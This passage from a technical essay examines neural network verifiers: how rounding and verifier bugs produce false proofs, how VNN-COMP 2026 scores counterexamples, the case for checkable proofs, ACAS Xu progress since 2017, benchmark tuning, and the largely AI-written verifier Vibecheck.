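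These results are weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for an honestly trained network. Szász and colleagues designed the faults to escape verifiers, and the hardest one didn't switch on in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried. *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* offers a rough comparison for ordinary networks. It translated small VNN-COMP networks into C code and reproduced the known counterexamples for all but two of 208 properties. The danger is greater when someone else supplies the network and has a reason to hide a fault. In that case, the verifier should at least use the same precision and order of operations as the deployed program.

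### Software verifiers on neural network code

Software verifiers check program code rather than an abstract network, and they model rounding directly. So far, they have been much less reliable on networks. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) ran six software verifiers on 607 properties of neural network code and found that a large share of the verdicts were wrong. They named incomplete support for C's mathematical functions as a likely cause.

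The second version of the benchmark has 912 instances, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. Eight software verifiers averaged correct verdicts on 11% of instances (about 100) and incorrect verdicts on 3% (about 27), with no answer on the rest. More than a fifth of their answers were therefore wrong. Giving the verifiers explicit code for the mathematical functions improved the results only slightly, so missing library support can't fully explain the poor results.

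The designers established many of the answers by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input, but for 125 of the 450 safe instances they had to rely on earlier results from VNN-COMP verifiers. A verifier that contradicts one of those 125 labels might be right. Publishing the answers seems to help developers, since most of the tools improved greatly in the year after the first version appeared.

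### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples, which is supposed to be easy. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it broke the instance's conditions by no more than a small tolerance. If the radius was 0.01, an image altered by slightly more than 0.01 could pass. One tool could then correctly prove robustness at 0.01 while another earned points for a counterexample just outside that radius.

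Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers closed this gap in 2026 by requiring the input to satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and allowed an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output conditions only. The table shows what happens when one tool reports a counterexample inside the radius, another reports a proof, and nobody submits another counterexample. The first column is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score in the organisers' run.

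| Wrong label's lead | Points for the counterexample | Points for the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00005 | 10 | −150 |
| −0.00005 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.002 | −150 | 10 |

In the middle row, both tools earn full points for contradictory answers, so the solved count includes an answer that must be wrong. This is still a sensible compromise. The organisers' run also has rounding error, so it can't establish which tool is right about the exact network, and neither tool should lose 150 points over so small a discrepancy.

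The published counts of incorrect results measure soundness poorly. The thirteen tools produced 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, including cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. Agate's output bug probably accounts for 955 of them. The other twelve tools produced 180, or 0.7% of their answers. NeuralSAT and nnenum accounted for 152 of those, and five tools had none.

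This rate can't be compared directly with the one for software verifiers. *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* has a label for every instance, so it reveals wrong proofs that would go unnoticed in the competition. For example, SobolBox had only two incorrect results in the competition, although its "verified" results aren't proofs.

### What one false proof costs

Verifier bugs rarely cause just one false proof. On one average-pooling network in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for all nine instances with hidden counterexamples. An isolated false proof among 10,000 test images could reasonably be ignored, because it would raise certified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the sampling error at a certified accuracy of 64%.

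If a verifier attacks each image before trying to prove it robust, a bug can produce false proofs only for images that would otherwise be undecided. On Kaulen's wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, such a bug could raise certified accuracy from 60.28% to as much as 74.61% without contradicting any known counterexample. At 8/255, it could add at most 1.32 points. Researchers who confirm even one false proof should therefore rerun every result that depends on the faulty code, even if that image barely changes the percentage.

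In the competition, a false proof costs 150 points if someone catches it and earns 10 if nobody does. Suppose a reported proof is right with probability p, and others catch a wrong one with probability d. The expected gain from reporting it is

> 10 − 160 · d · (1 − p).

If others catch every mistake, this gives the earlier threshold of 93.75% for p. If they catch one in ten, reporting a result raises the expected score whenever p is above 37.5%. If they catch fewer than one in sixteen, even a tool whose proofs are all false gains points on average. The penalty is therefore enough to deter false claims where counterexamples are easy to find, but it has little effect on benchmarks like the vision transformers. Adding instances with planted counterexamples would raise d, provided that tools couldn't recognise them.

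The competition also deducts the same 150 points for a missing counterexample as for a false proof. Anyone who opens the file can see that a counterexample is missing, but a false proof could lead an engineer to deploy an unsafe network. The tables would be more useful if they listed the two errors in separate columns, even if the penalties stayed equal.

Researchers working on certified training could adopt a simpler safeguard from the competition by running a second verifier that shares no code with the first. If the second verifier also certified all 300 images in a random sample of those the first had certified, the true rate of false proofs would probably be below 1%. For many networks, though, the second verifier would time out on the hardest proofs, which most need checking.

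### Proofs that a second program can check

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For example, the two-input network from the first section has inputs between −2 and 2, and the task is to prove that its output always exceeds −5. On the piece where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the output is −(x₁ + x₂), so a counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5. Adding the limits x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which is a contradiction. The proof would list the pieces and the inequalities to combine on each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover all the inputs and then do the additions with exact fractions.

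β-CROWN's bounds suit this approach, because they hold for every permitted value of β. The verifier may need many steps to find good values, but a checker could recompute the bounds once with the values supplied. It would still have to visit every piece, and a difficult proof may have a great many.

Checked proofs would allow verified results to be confirmed directly, as counterexamples already are. In the competition, d would be close to 1 for every benchmark, and mistakes could be caught without waiting for another entrant to find them. Certified accuracy would depend on the soundness of one small program instead of a large verifier that changes often. Certified accuracy and solved-instance counts might both fall at first, since writing and checking proofs takes time and some current results might not pass.

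Few verifiers can produce proofs so far. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof production works only with a specific verifier, so it can't test the many tools developed separately. Meanwhile, developers can use simpler checks. For example, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its own bounds. Any value outside those bounds reveals a bug, but sampling can miss the inputs that would produce one.

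A checker also has to interpret the network file correctly. If it used auto_LiRPA's old rule for average pooling, it would have accepted the same false proofs. A checker that uses exact arithmetic proves a result about the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so it would not have detected the faults Szász and colleagues planted unless the proof also described the deployed program's precision and order of operations.

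## ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026: measuring progress over time

Researchers need to test verifiers on the same instances over time to tell whether they are improving. Most competition benchmarks are too recent for this, or their designers have altered them. The main exception is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers have used to test verifiers since 2017.

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks to advise an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Each network has five inputs, which describe the state of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

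Ten properties describe safe behaviour for the ACAS Xu networks. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a network must not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 instances (4 × 45 + 6). Because these instances have no test images and no common radius, results on ACAS Xu are given as the number of instances solved rather than as certified accuracy.

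### From days to seconds

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first verifier to tackle these properties. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some didn't finish. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance, because 186 instances must fit into six hours. An instance that took a full day in 2017 and finishes within that limit today is solved at least 744 times faster.

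ACAS Xu was one of the five benchmarks at the first VNN-COMP in 2020. The teams used their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so their times can't be compared. In 2021 the organisers ran every tool on Amazon machines that cost about three dollars an hour. Bak and colleagues report that nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances within 116 seconds. Marabou, which still has the Reluplex procedure at its core, solved 183.

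In 2026, with the same limit, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The four leading tools of 2021 had already reported 138 proofs and 47 violations, so the best result improved by one proof in five years. The median tool solved 177 instances in 2021 and 179 in 2026.

After 2021, the solved count could barely rise, but runtimes could still fall. The 2021 report prints the log of one instance, in which property 2 holds. nnenum proved this in 6.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 64.8, while six other tools timed out. If the 2026 list has its instances in the same order as the 2021 list, it includes runtimes for property 2 on four other networks where it holds. On these, α,β-CROWN took between 2.2 and 2.5 seconds and nnenum between 2.1 and 8.9.

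nnenum's times are similar in both years, which suggests that the instances are of similar difficulty. α,β-CROWN seems to have become more than 25 times faster on them. With only one instance from 2021, this is a rough estimate, but the solved counts of 185 and 186 give no hint of any such change.

### Three tools that entered in both years

Such improvements could come from better algorithms, faster hardware, or tuning to instances that have been public for years. Only three tools entered both the 2021 and 2026 competitions, and their ACAS Xu results help a little to separate these causes.

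| Tool | Solved in 2021 | Machine in 2021 | Solved in 2026 | Machine in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 8 virtual processors, V100 graphics processor | 186 | 32 virtual processors, A10G graphics processor |
| nnenum | 185 | 48 virtual processors | 183 | 64 virtual processors |
| NNV | 29 | 48 virtual processors | 177 | 32 virtual processors, A10G graphics processor |

NNV improved by far the most, and the improvement must have come mainly from its software. The processors in its 2026 machine were probably somewhat faster than those in 2021, but the machine had fewer virtual processors, and NNV uses the graphics processor only for a probabilistic method that its team added for larger networks. NNV reported no counterexamples in 2021. It now begins each run by sampling inputs to look for one, and counterexamples make up 47 of the 148 instances it gained.

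nnenum shows how little a bigger machine can matter. It had 16 more virtual processors in 2026 and solved two fewer instances. It gained one proof, lost three counterexamples and received a penalty for one incorrect result. Stricter rules may explain part of the loss, since tools didn't have to supply their counterexamples in 2021.

α,β-CROWN's later machine had four times as many virtual processors as the earlier one and a newer graphics processor. But an A10G is far less than 25 times as fast as a V100, so most of the apparent speed-up probably came from the software too. These results can't show whether the software gain came from better algorithms or from better settings for this benchmark.

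### Crossing old solvers with new machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider (2020) separated the effects of algorithms and hardware on progress in SAT solving. They ran old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old computers, with about twenty years between old and new. They found that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

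An invented example shows what such a crossing can reveal. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 200.

| | Old machine | New machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old solver | 100 | 120 |
| New solver | 140 | 190 |

The total gain is 90 instances. Changing only the machine adds 20, and changing only the solver adds 40. The other 30 appear only when both change, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. Someone who had results only for the old solver on the old machine and the new solver on the new machine would see the gain of 90 but couldn't divide it.

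Much of the progress in neural network verifiers probably required both newer algorithms and newer hardware. Brix and colleagues report that all the teams used only CPUs in 2020, whereas the top three teams all chose machines with GPUs in 2022. The newer algorithms could use GPUs because bound propagation consists largely of matrix operations, which suit a GPU, and branch and bound can process many subproblems at once. Reluplex would gain little from the same hardware.

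Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on neural network verifiers. Bak and colleagues saw the need for one in 2021. They found clear progress since the previous year on ACAS Xu and a CIFAR-10 benchmark, but wrote that they couldn't tell how much of the speed-up came from algorithms and how much from better hardware.

A small comparison would run the 2021 and 2026 versions of α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, using both the newer machine and the one with a V100, a graphics processor from 2017. This would take at most about 24 hours and cost 72 dollars at three dollars an hour. The competition reports list the exact version of nearly every tool's code, and the V100 machine was still on the organisers' list in 2026. The main obstacle would be getting five-year-old software to install and run on the newer machine.

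### Tuning to familiar instances

Running every solver on every machine doesn't remove the effect of tuning. A newer solver may do well on old instances only because its developers had longer to study them. To limit this, the competition's organisers encouraged benchmark designers in 2021 to supply a script that generates fresh instances for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they required random instances. But ACAS Xu has a fixed list, so developers can test their tools on the exact instances used for scoring.

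Some developers have tuned their tools for ACAS Xu. For the 2021 competition, nnenum's developer adjusted its time limits for linear programming for this benchmark, and nnenum came first on it. But a tool can do very well on ACAS Xu without tuning. NeuralSAT, whose developers say they don't tune it, completed all 139 proofs in 2026 and missed only three of the 47 counterexamples. So tuning probably affects speed more than the solved count. Even an untuned tool may have benefited indirectly, since researchers have spent years keeping the methods that worked on ACAS Xu and dropping the ones that didn't.

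Two new benchmarks in the extended track of 2026 also use ACAS Xu networks. They use a new version of the specification language, in which a property can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same network. Judging by their names, isomorphic ACAS Xu tests whether two networks behave alike, and monotonic ACAS Xu tests whether an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Each has 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance.

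| Tool | Original, of 186 | Isomorphic, of 50 | Monotonic, of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 40 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 38 | 50 |
| CORA | 184 | 32 | 47 |
| NNV | 177 | 0 | 50 |

The three tools that tied on the original instances differ by up to 12 solved instances on the isomorphic ones. This could mean that some of them fit the old instances too closely. But a property of two networks is also harder to verify than a property of one, and the developers had only a few months to support the new language.

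A cleaner test for tuning would keep the 45 networks and their output conditions but use new input ranges. The new instances might be harder, so a lower solved count wouldn't be strong evidence of tuning by itself. If the count fell much more for heavily tuned tools than for NeuralSAT, tuning would be the likely reason.

### Vibecheck and what a high score shows

Vibecheck's second place in 2026 raises the question of how much readers can infer about a verifier's methods from a high score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak vibe-coded the tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It uses established methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (another geometric way to enclose a network's possible values), mixed-integer programming and the optimised bounds of α-CROWN. They say only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new.

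The same two researchers also entered nnenum, with a third colleague. nnenum has taken part since 2020 but solved fewer than half as many instances as Vibecheck in the regular track of 2026. It was at a disadvantage because it ran without a graphics processor and took part in only about half of the benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, where both tools could run every instance, the difference was only three instances. Much of Vibecheck's advantage therefore probably came from supporting more kinds of network and using better hardware, both of which take a lot of programming but no new theory.

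Vibecheck's result is good evidence that an AI model can write a fast and apparently reliable verifier when experts direct it. It also shows that a tool can rank near the top by implementing published methods well, so a high rank is weak evidence that a tool contains a new idea. Vibecheck's developers could test whether its branch-and-bound solver is an advance by replacing it with an established one, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many fewer instances the tool solves.

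Public benchmarks also suit this way of working unusually well, because a coding model needs frequent feedback and a benchmark gives a score after every change. For instances from earlier years, the model can compare its answers with those of other tools. But it may improve the score in ways that don't carry over to other problems.

The 2026 results give only a limited indication of whether this happened. Vibecheck's normalised scores averaged 94.9 in the regular track, which consists mostly of older benchmarks, and 93.5 on the four extended-track benchmarks that were new in 2026, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on old instances. But designers proposed the new benchmarks between April and June, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July, so developers could work on the new benchmarks too. Networks that nobody outside the organising team had seen would be a stronger test for Vibecheck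 and its rivals.

### What a solved benchmark says about larger networks

ACAS Xu is easier than most image benchmarks in one important way. Its networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. Halving all five ranges gives 32 pieces, and halving them again gives 1,024. Several verifiers switch to this method when a network has few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give a number of pieces with 925 digits. Verifiers for image classifiers have to split on individual ReLUs instead, so a perfect result on ACAS Xu is weak evidence of how well a verifier will handle image classifiers.

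Brix and colleagues report that the largest network in the competition grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020, the first year, to about 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022, roughly a 160-fold increase. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 is still the one from 2022, an image classifier called VGG-16.

The 2021 figure exaggerates the growth. It comes from networks that look up positions in a database, and nearly all of their parameters are zero. The file format couldn't store such networks compactly, so the largest files were 336.5 MB, though they shrank to less than 2 MB when compressed.

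The next table lists some benchmarks from 2026, ordered by the size of their largest network. The last column shows how many of the 13 tools solved at least half of the instances.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSNC-ReLU (flight control) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 11 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 3 |
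| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 6 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 4 |

Solve rates don't fall steadily as networks grow. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on a network with 138 million parameters but just over 60% of instances on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck completed any proofs on it. Tools must determine whether a controller keeps a small drone stable across whole regions of possible states, which is much harder than the network's size suggests.

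The result on VGG-16 is also less impressive than you would expect from its number of parameters. Its 18 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. If only one pixel can change, most ReLUs will stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few to split. The timeouts are also generous, averaging 20 minutes per instance. Brix and colleagues say the unsolved challenge for large networks is verifying properties that let many inputs vary at once. They also list small networks trained with little regularization as a challenge, because these need extremely precise bounds.

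Comparing solve rates from year to year wouldn't reveal a trend, because benchmark designers adjust the difficulty. Brix and colleagues advise them to avoid tasks that no tool or every tool can solve. If designers follow this advice, solve rates will stay in the middle even if verifiers improve.

Designers also simplify the networks so that verifiers can handle them. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022 and now has two. The benchmark based on YOLOv2, a program that detects objects in images, replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Larger networks in the competition therefore suggest that designers expect more of verifiers, but they don't show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. The certified accuracy of image classifiers produced by certified training has barely risen at larger radii since 2021, even though the tools solved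 more of the competition's instances.

### Benchmarks for tracking progress

The organisers have already tried to keep one benchmark for comparisons between years. In 2021 they combined two CIFAR-10 networks from the first competition with a larger one in a set called cifar2020, which didn't count towards the ranking. They took the first 100 test images for each network and removed the misclassified ones.

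Cifar2020 is one of the few competition benchmarks whose results can be converted into certified accuracy, because each network has a fixed radius and the designers removed only images that would count as failures anyway. In 2021, α,β-CROWN completed 148 proofs. Dividing this by the 300 original network-image pairs gives an average certified accuracy of 49.3% across the three networks. By the end of the 2022 competition, the tools had solved nearly all the instances, so Brix and colleagues considered cifar2020 too insensitive to measure further progress.

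They suggested choosing one difficult and representative benchmark every year and keeping it as a scored benchmark in later competitions. They also wanted stricter limits on tuning, because a tool tuned for one year's benchmarks can do badly on another's for reasons unrelated to its methods. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still list less tuning and scored benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for future competitions.

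The organisers could pair a fixed set of instances with a second set, drawn anew each year from the same networks by the same rule. A fixed set alone wouldn't be enough, because developers would tune to it and the best tools would eventually solve all of it, as happened with ACAS Xu. If a tool improves on the fixed set but not on the new one, its developers have probably tuned it to the fixed instances.

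Shorter time limits could keep a solved benchmark useful for longer. α,β-CROWN needs only about two seconds for many ACAS Xu instances, so a two-second limit would separate the best tools again. However, the organisers correct for start-up time, and a small error in that correction could decide whether an instance counts as solved. For α,β-CROWN in 2026, the correction was 5.6 seconds, more than twice as long as many of the proofs. Brix and colleagues suggest giving each tool a batch of properties at once, so that it starts up only once.

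The organisers could also distinguish software improvements from hardware improvements by rerunning the previous year's winner on the current machines. This became easier in 2026, when they published the program that runs the competition, which anyone can now use on their own server.
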